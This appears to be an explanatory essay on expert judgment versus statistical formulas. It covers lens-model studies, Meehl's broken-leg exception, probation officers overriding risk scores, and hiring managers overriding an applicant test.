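$R_e$ is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the facts, so it measures how predictable the outcome is. $R_s$ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them, so it measures the expert's consistency. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums, and is 1 when the expert weights the facts perfectly. $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the outcome and of the judgments that the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the expert has noticed a valid pattern that a weighted sum can't express, or knows something that isn't in the recorded facts.

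A hypothetical expert with $G = 0.8$, $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0$ has a validity of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A model of the expert uses the same weights with perfect consistency ($R_s = 1$), which raises validity to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The best formula would reach 0.60. Inconsistency therefore lowers the expert's validity by 0.14, and wrong weights lower it by another 0.12. The expert would need a $C$ of about 0.25 to do as well as the model.

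Goldberg's typical judge had a $G$ of .68, an $R_e$ of .46, an $R_s$ of .77 and a $C$ of .08. Replacing this judge with a perfectly consistent linear model of the judge raises validity only from .28 to .31, partly because the model loses any valid patterns the judge had noticed that it can't represent. Correcting the model's weights then raises validity to .46. Inconsistency was therefore a smaller problem than wrong weights for the MMPI judges, even though Goldberg's study is the standard demonstration of inconsistency.

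In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein nevertheless call noise the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. Noise probably contributes, but the case is less clear than they suggest, because $R_s$ does not measure noise directly. An expert who consistently applies a complicated rule that no weighted sum can reproduce exactly will also have an $R_s$ below 1. To measure noise itself, a researcher has to give the same expert the same case twice.

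Dawes found that in various situations, formulas with random weights predicted better than judges, and even better than models of those judges, provided that each predictor counted in the right direction. This suggests that a judge model's success has little to do with the judge's particular weights. But a formula with random weights is also perfectly consistent, so the finding doesn't rule out inconsistency as a reason judges lose to formulas.

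Dawes and colleagues divide a judgment into a part that a weighted sum can reproduce, a random part and a reliable remainder that might reflect intuition. They report that the remainder is consistently unrelated to accuracy, so they expect a formula to become less accurate when experts adjust it. Later evidence suggests that the remainder has almost no relation to accuracy for people in general but a stronger one for experts.

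### How much consistency is worth

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) gathered lens model results for 259 tasks from five decades of research (the final 2008 version covers 249). People's average validity was .55, and the estimated validity of models of their judgments was .64. The other terms averaged .81 for $G$, .79 for $R_e$, .80 for $R_s$ and .05 for $C$. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues, and their outcomes were much more predictable than psychiatric diagnoses. Karelaia and Hogarth also did not test the models on new cases, so the models' lead of .09 is somewhat larger than it would be in use.

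The average $C$ was .17 in tasks with expert judges and .03 in tasks with novices. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that a high $C$ often means that people are using information the researchers did not record. The experts' weights were no better than the novices'. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

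*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) is a meta-analysis of tasks that resembled real decisions, excluding studies in which people had feedback. Models built to copy people's judgments did better than those people in 42 of the 52 tasks, with an average lead of .07. The lead was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts, with a plausible range for experts of −.07 to .10. Removing inconsistency may therefore improve experts' judgments only slightly or not at all.

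Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) disputed these small figures in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, arguing that earlier reviews had not properly corrected for flaws in study design. When Kaufmann and Wittmann applied such corrections to a subset of their studies, the models' average lead rose to .23. Corrections for measurement error estimate the lead that models would have with perfect measurement, so the uncorrected .07 is a better guide to what a hospital would gain from using a model.

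Some models did clearly worse than the people they copied. One old study asked clinicians to estimate people's IQ from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the clinicians beat their own models by about .15. They had evidently noticed something in the responses that a weighted sum could not capture. A model that removes the noise from people's judgments can therefore also remove some of their skill.

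### Wrong weights

A model of a judge reproduces the judge's mistakes. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, the models of Einhorn's three pathologists predicted survival no better than the pathologists had, although formulas fitted to the survival times did find some predictive information in the same nine ratings. If the pathologists' weights had little to do with survival, applying them more consistently could not help.

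People tend to weight cues less well when there are more of them. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, the average $G$ was .88 for tasks with two or three cues and .71 for tasks with more. People were most accurate, with an average validity of .66, when all the cues deserved equal weight, and least accurate, at .51, when each cue deserved more weight than all the less important ones combined. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start with a simplified idea of the task, which does little harm when the cues matter about equally.

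A study of parole in Pennsylvania shows how badly professionals can weigh facts they already have. Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers there saw 1,035 prisoners and rated their prospects and the risk that they would commit further crimes. The parole board reached a final decision in 743 of the cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the parolees failed over the following year, and Dawes and colleagues report that none of the ratings predicted failure. The highest correlation was .06. A formula using the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22, which is still weak. The interviewers had not simply ignored these background facts, since their ratings were correlated with them.

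The interviewers did a little better at judging how serious any new crimes would be. Their ratings of how likely a man was to be violent correlated .27 with the seriousness of new offenses, but a history of heroin use alone correlated .45.

Meehl thought clinicians often went wrong by neglecting the base rate. Suppose a sign on a psychological test appears in 10% of patients with brain damage and 5% of other patients, and one patient in ten has brain damage. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have brain damage and 10 of them show the sign, as do 45 of the other 900. Only 10 of the 55 patients with the sign, or 18%, have brain damage.

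The sign is still evidence, since it raises the probability of brain damage from 10% to 18%. But a clinician who diagnoses brain damage whenever the sign appears will make 135 mistakes (45 false diagnoses and 90 missed cases), while one who never diagnoses brain damage will make 100. Never diagnosing brain damage would still be a bad policy, because missing a case may do far more harm than a false alarm. In a specialist unit where half the patients have brain damage, the same sign would indicate a 67% chance, so a clinician who learned to interpret it there would rely on it far too much in an ordinary clinic.

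Experience is also a poor way to learn which signs are valid. A clinician who has seen 100 patients in the ordinary clinic will have seen about ten with brain damage. Even if the sign is valid, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten showed it. If it is worthless and appears in 5% of all patients, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten did. A clinician who remembers that one patient may come to believe in an association that doesn't exist, especially if the sign seems like something brain damage would cause. To check, the clinician would also have to count the patients who had the sign but not the condition, and those who had the condition but not the sign.

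Judging by resemblance can distort weights even when the association is real. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but were too impressed by whether a young man looked like a player. They also ask readers to guess the grade point average of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Most people guess an average as impressive as her early reading. If the correlation between early reading and college grades were .2, and Julie were two standard deviations above average as a reader, the best guess would put her grades only 0.4 standard deviations above average. In that case, most people would be giving her early reading five times the weight it deserves.

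### What experience fails to teach

Practice should correct wrong weights if experts find out which of their predictions failed, but often they don't. The Pennsylvania board released about 85% of the prisoners whose cases it decided, and about three quarters of those it released got through the first year. An interviewer who followed up every parolee would have seen about three successes for every failure and might have taken this as proof of good judgment, even though the ratings had no relation to the results. Choosing prisoners at random would have produced much the same record. The interviewer also couldn't have learned whether the prisoners who were refused parole would have succeeded.

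Some predictions also bring about their own outcomes. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and his hunches kept coming true because he was infecting them. He got prompt and accurate feedback about who developed typhoid, but he couldn't see what would have happened if he hadn't touched them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings that teach people the wrong lesson "wicked."

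Hindsight makes even accurate feedback less useful. Once we know an outcome, it seems more predictable than it was, and we tend to remember our earlier opinion as closer to the truth. A psychiatrist who learns that a patient has attacked someone can usually find warning signs in the file, and may sincerely remember being worried. The signs would seem less telling if the psychiatrist also reread the files of patients who had the same signs and never hurt anybody.

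Writing predictions down and counting the results would remove much of this problem. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinic could do this without changing its daily work, because it makes the predictions anyway. A clerk or a first-year trainee could tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases had accumulated. But seeing poor results does not necessarily make people less confident in their judgments. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He named this feeling the "illusion of validity."

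Learning each outcome may not be enough either. Karelaia and Hogarth examined 163 tasks in which people practiced, for an average of 103 trials. People improved with practice, but telling them the outcome of each case did not help once the researchers controlled for differences in the tasks and in people's initial performance. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did help. This fits Rorer and Goldberg's experiment, in which thousands of practice diagnoses failed to bring anyone up to the level of the Goldberg Rule. Outcome feedback is probably useful for some tasks, though, since the laypeople who matched COMPAS learned the result after each prediction. An organization that already knows how the cues relate to the outcome can teach its experts more by telling them than by leaving them to work it out case by case. It could also put that knowledge straight into a formula.

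### When to trust intuition

Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied professionals, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions under pressure. They began their joint article expecting to disagree but found that they mostly agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition.

Kahneman and Klein both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. They infer two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. In the lens model, the first condition concerns $R_e$, and learning should improve $G$ and $R_s$.

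Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would work and adopted it if they saw no problem. More than a decade of fires, real and imagined, had taught them to recognize signs that a house was about to collapse. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by questioning the nurses about particular cases. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Once the researchers had described the cues, other nurses learned them in a training program, and a formula could use them too.

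Stock traders do not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed which shares would rise, their prices would already have risen. Long-term political forecasters don't seem to meet it either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of people who simply read newspapers. But people can become skilled at tasks with uncertain outcomes. A good poker player loses many hands but makes better bets with practice, because the odds are stable and the results come quickly.

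Experts can't tell from their own confidence whether they meet the conditions for reliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality, so several weak facts that repeat the same point can make someone very sure. They advise judging an intuition by the environment it comes from and the person's history of learning in that environment.

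The lists of professions that the psychologist James Shanteau drew up in 1992 fit the two conditions well. He found evidence of real expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, grain inspectors and chess masters, and poor performance among clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and stockbrokers. The second list includes most of the professions that researchers have compared with formulas since the 1920s. It is therefore risky to apply the results of those comparisons to grain inspectors, for example, but they are no less relevant to courts or admissions offices.

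Even when both conditions are met, a formula may beat the expert. Kahneman and Klein point out that their fields measure expertise differently. Klein's field usually identifies experts by asking their colleagues, and treats the best practitioners as the standard. Kahneman's field compares experts with a model that makes the best possible use of the information. A fire commander may be far better than a novice and still worse than a formula that uses the same cues, and comparing commanders with each other can't show whether the formula would do better.

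Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both Shanteau's list of professions with good expert judgment and his list of those with poor judgment, because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this uneven skill is normal. An auditor may be reliable on unpaid bills and much less so on signs of fraud. A hospital would therefore do better to ask which of a doctor's predictions are trustworthy than whether the doctor is an expert.

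### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters get better feedback than Meehl's clinicians did. Someone who predicts tomorrow's highest temperature knows the answer by tomorrow night. The forecast doesn't change the temperature, and the thermometer records it every day, whatever the forecaster expected. Because each prediction is a number, a forecaster who kept a record of them would have little room for hindsight bias.

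Thomas Stewart, Paul Roebber and Lance Bosart studied two experienced forecasters and two students in 1997. Each predicted temperature and rainfall on 149 to 178 occasions, with 12 to 24 pieces of information available. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, replacing the forecasters with models of their own judgments did not improve any of the four kinds of forecast. Karelaia and Hogarth cite the study as an example of "incredibly accurate" judgment and contrast it with the "abysmal" performance of Einhorn's pathologists.

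Four people are a small sample, and since two of them were students, the regularity of the weather may matter more than long experience. The comparison doesn't show that the forecasters could beat a computer. A model of a forecaster includes only what that forecaster pays attention to, whereas fitting a formula to past weather can produce better weights.

Forecasters are less successful with hail, as Kahneman and Klein note. In another study in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection, seven meteorologists estimated the probability of hail from radar scans. Models of their judgments did no better than they did, so inconsistency was not holding them back. Hail is much rarer than rain, so even daily forecasters have few chances to learn what comes before it.

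## Probation officers who override a risk score, and the broken-leg exception

The meteorologists who judged hail had the same radar scans as the models built to copy them, but people at work often know something that the formula leaves out, and sometimes one such fact settles the case. The standard example comes from Meehl's 1954 book. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist who studies leisure has an equation that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on a certain Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thighbone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, which would lead anyone to abandon the 84% estimate.

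Meehl took the broken-leg example seriously. Each fact like a broken leg is too rare to include in a formula, but there are many such facts. If there were 20 and each applied to one person in 500, about 4% of people would have at least one.

His answer was that an exception is itself a prediction, so its accuracy has to be checked too. A clinician can do better than a formula only in cases where the two disagree. Clinicians generally don't do better overall, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula. Clinicians overlook this because they think of the errors they could have corrected and forget the correct predictions they would have overturned. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss."

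### When an override pays

Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. If someone reverses its predictions in 100 cases picked at random, about 70 right predictions become wrong and about 30 wrong ones become right, which leaves about 660 correct. Now suppose the person reverses only 20 predictions, all in true exceptions, and the formula was right in just 2 of them. That loses 2 correct predictions and gains 18, for a total of 716. Overriding improves accuracy only in the kinds of cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time, and this formula is wrong only 30% of the time overall.

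The professor's 84% chance of going to the movies amounts to odds of 5.25 to 1, so a new fact makes staying home the better bet only if it is more than 5.25 times as common on nights he stays home as on nights he goes out. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. But suppose a colleague mentions that the professor looked tired, and he looks tired twice as often before a night at home as before a night out. The odds fall to about 2.6 to 1, or 72%, so the best prediction is still that he will go.

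According to Grove and Meehl, the cast is so convincing because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it does to a person's movements. A probation officer who believes that a man's new friends will lead him back to crime may be wrong about the friends, their influence, or both. Grove and Meehl therefore advise clinicians to set a high threshold for overruling an equation.

They also admit a gap in their argument. Many disagreements between clinicians and formulas have nothing to do with special facts. The clinician may weigh the same facts badly or inconsistently, and these disagreements could hide a smaller number of good exceptions. Suppose a clinician disagrees with the formula above in 200 of the 1,000 cases. Twenty are true exceptions, and the clinician is right in 18 of them. In the other 180, the clinician is right only 60 times. The clinician's total is 656, well below the formula's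 700. Giving up only the 20 exceptions would lower the total to 640, while giving up only the other 180 disagreements would raise it to 716. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds.

The rule about being wrong more than half the time also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If failing to watch someone who reoffends were four times as bad as closely watching someone who would not reoffend, it would make sense to closely watch everyone whose risk was above 20%. That is a reason to lower the cutoff for everyone, which an agency can do without any officer deciding the score is wrong about a particular person.

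### What federal officers did

Some of the largest records of people overriding a formula come from probation. In the US federal system, officers score each person they supervise on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 factors, such as criminal history, work and drug use. The total runs from 0 to 18 and places the person in one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. The level guides how closely the officer supervises them. An officer who thinks the score misstates the risk can choose a different level with a superior's approval. Under judicial policy, such overrides should be relatively rare.

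Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people who had their first assessment between August 2012 and July 2017, and counted new arrests over the following 24 months. Officers overrode the score for 27,480 of them, or 10.6%, and about 99% of those overrides raised the risk level. Officers lowered the level for only 33 of the roughly 22,000 people who scored high.

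Officers made these changes on two different grounds. Policy lets them override the score of anyone in certain groups, chiefly people with sex-offense convictions, and also people who are persistently violent, severely mentally ill, or young with long criminal records. Any other override is discretionary and needs a written justification. The AUCs below cover only the people whose levels officers changed:

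| Ground for override | People | Placed in the high level | AUC of the original levels | AUC of the officers' levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offense policy | 12,321 | 93% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 70% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 31% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 62% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Much of the overall drop in AUC from 0.67 to 0.56 comes from the sex-offense overrides, few of which were judgments about single cases. Officers put nearly everyone in that group in the same level, in effect applying a crude formula with one factor. A label that almost everyone shares can't rank people, so an AUC close to 0.5 for this group was unavoidable. The overall drop is therefore weaker evidence against the officers' judgment of individual cases than it seems.

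The override may not have been meant as a forecast either. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten report in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study of 58,524 of these assessments, that policy recommended starting people with sex-offense convictions in the highest level while the officer reviewed their history. The federal system has since told officers to complete the background investigation before they assign a level. The AUC is also based on arrests for any crime, whereas officers who override these scores are probably most worried about another sex offense.

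The discretionary overrides are the better test of Meehl's exception. They also made the risk levels less accurate, but the drop was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.63.

### The reasons officers gave

Most of the federal officers' reasons did not resemble the broken-leg exception. Cohen and Lowenkamp's team could classify the written reasons for 11,502 of the discretionary overrides. The most common was drug or alcohol abuse, in 25% of cases, followed by mental health problems in 14%, and by failure to comply with supervision and a violent history or tendency, each in 12%. More than half of the reasons concerned factors that the PCRA already measures.

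Counting a fact that is already in the score can push someone over a cutoff. A hypothetical man with 9 points, one of them for his drug problem, is one point short of the moderate level. If his officer moves him up because of the drugs, the same problem has counted twice. The officer might reply that one point is too little for a serious addiction. That may be true, but people are usually worse than formulas at deciding how much each factor should count. The officer's claim also applies to everyone with a serious addiction, so the agency could test it on past cases and change the scoring.

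Another 36% of the discretionary overrides involved matters such as mental illness or sex offenses that belonged under the policy headings, so not all discretionary overrides were judgments about individuals. Other overrides were not predictions. About 9% of the classified overrides mentioned location monitoring, which takes up an officer's time whether or not the person is likely to reoffend, so it is a little unfair to score them as failed predictions.

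A Quebec study, *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), supports the same conclusion. It used decision trees, which split people step by step into groups, to see whose scores officers changed among 15,744 people. Officers rarely overrode scores, and they did so under a few specific combinations of circumstances. Frechette and Lussier attribute the overrides to a perceived mismatch between a person's predicted risk and how the system needed to manage that person. Overrides based on one-off facts would have formed a less regular pattern.

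### A prediction that changes its own outcome

The federal results have an alternative explanation. Officers who raise someone's risk level then supervise that person more closely, and may prevent the crimes they feared. The same problem makes studies of psychiatrists who predict violence harder to interpret.

Suppose 100 people each have a 20% risk according to their scores, and officers move them all up a level, which means closer supervision. In one case, the officers have noticed a real risk that the scores missed. Without closer supervision 40 of the 100 would have been arrested, and the supervision prevents half of those arrests. In the other case, the officers have noticed nothing and the extra supervision has no effect. Both cases end with 20 arrests, as the scores predicted.

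Cohen and Lowenkamp's team considered this explanation and rejected it. They pointed out that the total arrest rate of the overridden people was 15.0% whether they were grouped by their original levels or their adjusted ones, and took this as a sign that the officers had merely reshuffled people. But both totals count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people, so they have to be equal, whether closer supervision prevented half of all arrests or caused some. To learn what supervision did, we would need to know how many of these people would have been arrested without it, and we can't learn that by regrouping them.

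The team's other, more informative comparison paired overridden people with people who had no override but had similar scores in each area of the PCRA, were similar in age, race and sex, and lived in the same court district. The team found matches for 94% of the discretionary overrides. The overridden people's odds of arrest were about half those of their matches. This doesn't show that officers had singled out the safer people, because the calculation entered each overridden person at the level the officer had chosen. A man who scored low and whom the officer moved to high was compared with people who had scored high, so he was less likely to be arrested than they were.

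The published odds ratios allow a fairer comparison, because they can be turned back into approximate arrest rates for the matched people. These are the rates for the discretionary overrides:

| Level | Overridden people, grouped by score | Matched people without an override | Overridden people, grouped by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | about 7% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | about 17% | 7.6% |
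| Moderate | 29.3% | about 27% | 18.1% |
| High | 18.8% | about 37% | 21.7% |

The officers moved people too far. Police arrested about 22% of the people officers had placed in the high level, compared with about 37% of the matched people whose scores had put them there. Both groups were supposed to get the same intensity of supervision, so supervision could explain the gap only if close supervision worked much better on people with low scores than on people with high ones.

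It is harder to say whether the officers had noticed anything at all. Overridden people were arrested slightly more often than others with similar scores, such as 20.6% against about 17% at the low/moderate level. The true difference in risk was larger than these figures show if closer supervision prevented some crimes, and smaller if it meant that police heard about more of them. Matching can't resolve this because it balances the two groups only on the facts in the data, and an officer with a genuine broken-leg exception is acting on a fact they don't contain. The team also did not match people on the crime that had led to their supervision, because too many people with sex-offense convictions would have had no match.

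Critics have long objected that people act on their predictions. Dawes and colleagues discuss a 1983 study in which clinicians did worse than a formula at predicting violence on a psychiatric ward, possibly because the staff took precautions with the patients they feared. They reply that such explanations are always possible, but that critics have to invent a new one for each study and seldom offer evidence for it. This reply seems right about the literature as a whole, but it is less convincing for probation, where the purpose of an override is to change how closely an officer supervises someone.

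An agency could settle the matter with an experiment. Supervisors already have to approve each override, so they could refuse a random half of the requests and keep those people at the level their scores indicated. Arrests in the refused group would show how risky the people were under ordinary supervision, and the difference in arrests between the two groups would show what the extra supervision achieved. Nobody in the refused group would get less supervision than normal, because the original level is the default under federal policy.

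### The overrides that went down

The few downward overrides are easier to interpret. Supervision became lighter, so if supervision prevents crime, it would have made these people look worse.

Officers used their discretion to move 175 people into the low level. Police arrested 17 of them, compared with about 30 expected at the rate for matched people who had scored low/moderate, and some of the 175 had scored higher than low/moderate. There is a hint of the same pattern in the last row of the table. Officers moved down all 32 high scorers in the discretionary group, and police arrested 6 of them, compared with about 12 expected at the rate for similar people. The two groups may overlap, and a couple of hundred people out of 259,571 is weak evidence. Light supervision may also mean that fewer crimes are detected.

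Still, we would expect this if officers followed Meehl's advice about a high threshold only when lowering a supervision level. An officer who supervises a harmless person too closely is unlikely to hear any complaint, whereas one who relaxes supervision of a person who then commits a serious crime will have to explain the decision. Officers may therefore lower a level only when they have a very good reason. The federal data can't confirm that, since Cohen and Lowenkamp's team reported the reasons for all discretionary overrides together.

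One Canadian study is evidence against this reading. Guay and Parent (2018), in *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk*, studied 3,646 people on probation or released from custody. Officers changed the risk levels of 237 people, 144 of them downward, but the AUC among the overridden people still fell. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few people, but lowering a level does not seem to be a reliable sign of good judgment.

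### Ontario, Ohio and young offenders

The Canadian studies mostly concern the Level of Service tools, questionnaires that score people on criminal history and on needs that might lead them back to crime. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) compared 1,905 people with sex-offense convictions and 24,245 others. Officers overrode the score for 35% of those with sex-offense convictions and 15% of the others. They raised the risk level about nine times as often as they lowered it, and the adjusted levels predicted every kind of reoffending less well than the original ones. In 2015 the same researchers reported similar losses in predictive accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. The two studies have such similar totals, 26,150 and 26,450, that they probably share many records and should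 not count as independent results.

The largest Canadian study, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021), used the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode 15.4% of the scores, raising the risk level in 94.1% of those cases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Officers also used overrides at different rates depending on a person's gender, race and offense, which matters for fairness even where it doesn't affect accuracy.

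Stephen Wormith, who co-wrote the 2012, 2015 and 2021 studies, received royalties from sales of one of the Level of Service tools. Christopher Lowenkamp, who co-wrote the federal study, had also co-written the paper on how the PCRA was built. These ties do not undermine the arrest counts, but people who build a tool have some interest in finding that users should not override it, and tools tend to look better in their designers' own studies.

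Overrides are sometimes common with young people, although *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, 2022) describes overrides of the youth version of the Level of Service tool as a step for exceptional cases. In a 2016 study of 388 young Canadians, Fred Schmidt and colleagues found that professionals had overridden the scores of 74% of those with sex offenses and 42% of the rest. Every override raised the risk level, and the adjusted levels predicted violent, nonviolent and sexual reoffending less accurately than the original ones.

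The result was milder in a study of 11,008 young people in Ohio, where professionals overrode 7% of the scores and the tool's accuracy fell slightly but not significantly. Because the other 93% of the levels stayed the same, accuracy across the whole group would barely change whether the overrides were good or bad, so the federal figures for the overridden people alone are more useful than a figure for everybody.

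### Limiting overrides without banning them

Developers of risk tools have suggested that officers override no more than 10% of scores, and perhaps only 2% or 3%. Ontario's rate of 15.4% is above both limits. Cohen and Lowenkamp's team point out that nobody has worked out the best rate. There is probably no single best rate, because the value of overrides depends on how often the formula is wrong in the cases officers choose. A limit could still help if it made officers save their overrides for the cases with the strongest reasons.

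The same team advises against banning overrides. Officers who think the score has replaced their judgment may ignore it and supervise low-risk people closely anyway, or change their answers to the 15 questions to get the total they want. Changing the answers would be worse than an open override because it would corrupt the data the agency needs to check its formula. An override leaves the original score on record beside the officer's decision.

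That record makes it possible to score exceptions as Meehl wanted. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding the facts that clinicians believe are important, including their overall impressions, to the formula and testing whether they improve it. The federal system has written reasons for thousands of discretionary overrides, along with the later arrests of the same people. It could compare the arrest rate for each reason with the rate for others with the same score, and add to the PCRA any reason that predicted arrests. Closer supervision after an override would still blur the results, unless the agency also refused some override requests at random. Facts as rare as a professor's hip cast would never appear often enough to test this way, so an officer would still have to decide those cases alone.

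## Managers who hire against a job test

A probation officer who overrides a risk score also changes how much supervision the person gets, which makes it hard to tell whether the officer was right. Hiring largely avoids this problem at firms where the manager who picks the workers does not supervise them afterwards. But as in graduate admissions, the records contain no results for rejected applicants.

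*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; revised 2017, published 2018) studies 15 firms as they adopted an online test for job applicants. The company that sells the test supplied the data but did not let the economists name the job, which resembled data entry or call center work. Each worker did a single task alone. Turnover was expensive because the median worker stayed only 99 days, several weeks of which could be paid training.

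The test took 30 to 60 minutes and covered computer skills, personality, cognitive ability and situations that might come up at work. The company scored it by comparing earlier applicants' answers with how long they had stayed and how well they had worked, so the score was an actuarial prediction. Managers saw each applicant's score as a color, and about 48% of applicants were green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Among hires who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92. The hiring firms encouraged managers to use the colors but let them hire the people they preferred.

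### What the test added

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so locations with the test could be compared with those still without it. If hires' average stay rises from 100 days to 130 at one location after the test arrives, and from 100 to 105 over the same period at locations without it, the extra 25 days are a reasonable estimate of the test's effect.

The usual figure for the gain is 15%. It comes from the 2015 draft, which covered 131 locations, and appears in *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by NBER, the economics research organization that circulated the paper. In the 2017 revision, which covers 127 locations and 266,000 hires, the estimated gain is just over 25%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 43%. The larger estimate allows for the 21% of workers who had not yet left when the data ended. Among workers who had left,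 the gain was 14%.

The firms did not introduce the test across locations in random order, but turnover at a location before the test did not predict when the location would get it. The gain comes from comparing managers who had the test with managers who did not, so it can't show whether the test alone would have done better.

### Counting exceptions

An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one does. Hoffman and colleagues counted exceptions among the people each manager was considering at one location in one month:

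$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h G_u + R_h\,(G_u + Y_u)}{\text{largest number possible}}$$

$G$, $Y$ and $R$ are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, and the subscripts stand for hired and unhired. Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. Four greens went unhired, so the yellow hire counts as four exceptions. The most exceptions possible is 16, from hiring both reds, so the exception rate is 4/16, or 25%. The average exception rate in the actual data was 22%. Managers did pay some attention to the test, since 86% of hires came from groups of applicants in which they made fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

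A manager may make exceptions because of private information or because of a bias or mistake. The economists' model gives a manager this payoff from hiring someone:

$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b$$

Here $a$ is the applicant's value to the firm, $b$ is anything else that attracts the manager, and $k$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the manager puts on $b$. The term $b$ could include shared hobbies or a trait that the manager wrongly believes makes a good worker. Managers make more exceptions when they have better information about $a$ or when $k$ is larger. If better information were the only cause of exceptions, the managers who made the most exceptions would also make the best hires.

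Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. Compared with another manager at the same location, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who stayed roughly 6% less time, or five or six days for the median worker. With every control included, this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the true figure could be anything up to about 10%. The pattern is stronger across locations. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at those one standard deviation above average.

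These comparisons suggest that managers who made many exceptions made too many. They don't show that managers should make none, because those who made few may have chosen them well, and a few good exceptions can improve on a formula in hiring, as in probation.

The economists also compared passed-over applicants who were hired from the same pool in a later month with the lower-scoring applicants hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen over them, a difference that could easily be chance. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red. The evidence against hiring reds is therefore much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows. According to NBER, the figures in the earlier draft were 8%, 24% and 17%, so they depend a good deal on the method. Most passed-over applicants never got a job at these firms, and the ones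 who did may have been the best of them, which would make the managers' first choices look worse than they were.

The data also leave out job offers, so if every green applicant turns down the job and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception the manager chose to make. The main result held when the analysis included only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such refusals were less likely to force a yellow hire.

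### Other things a manager might want

Managers could have been giving up length of stay for something else, such as speed. A manager might sensibly hire a fast worker who will probably leave after two months over a slow one who will stay for six. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues used output per hour, such as calls handled, which they had for about a quarter of hires at six of the firms. If managers were trading length of stay for speed, those who made more exceptions should have hired more productive people. Their hires were slightly less productive, though not significantly so, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1% of average output for each standard deviation of exceptions.

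This is good evidence that managers were not giving up other benefits to get faster workers, but the study doesn't measure how accurately people entered data or how they treated callers. It also has no output figures for people who left during training. Because it has no data on workers' race, sex or age, it can't show whether exceptions made hiring fairer or less fair.

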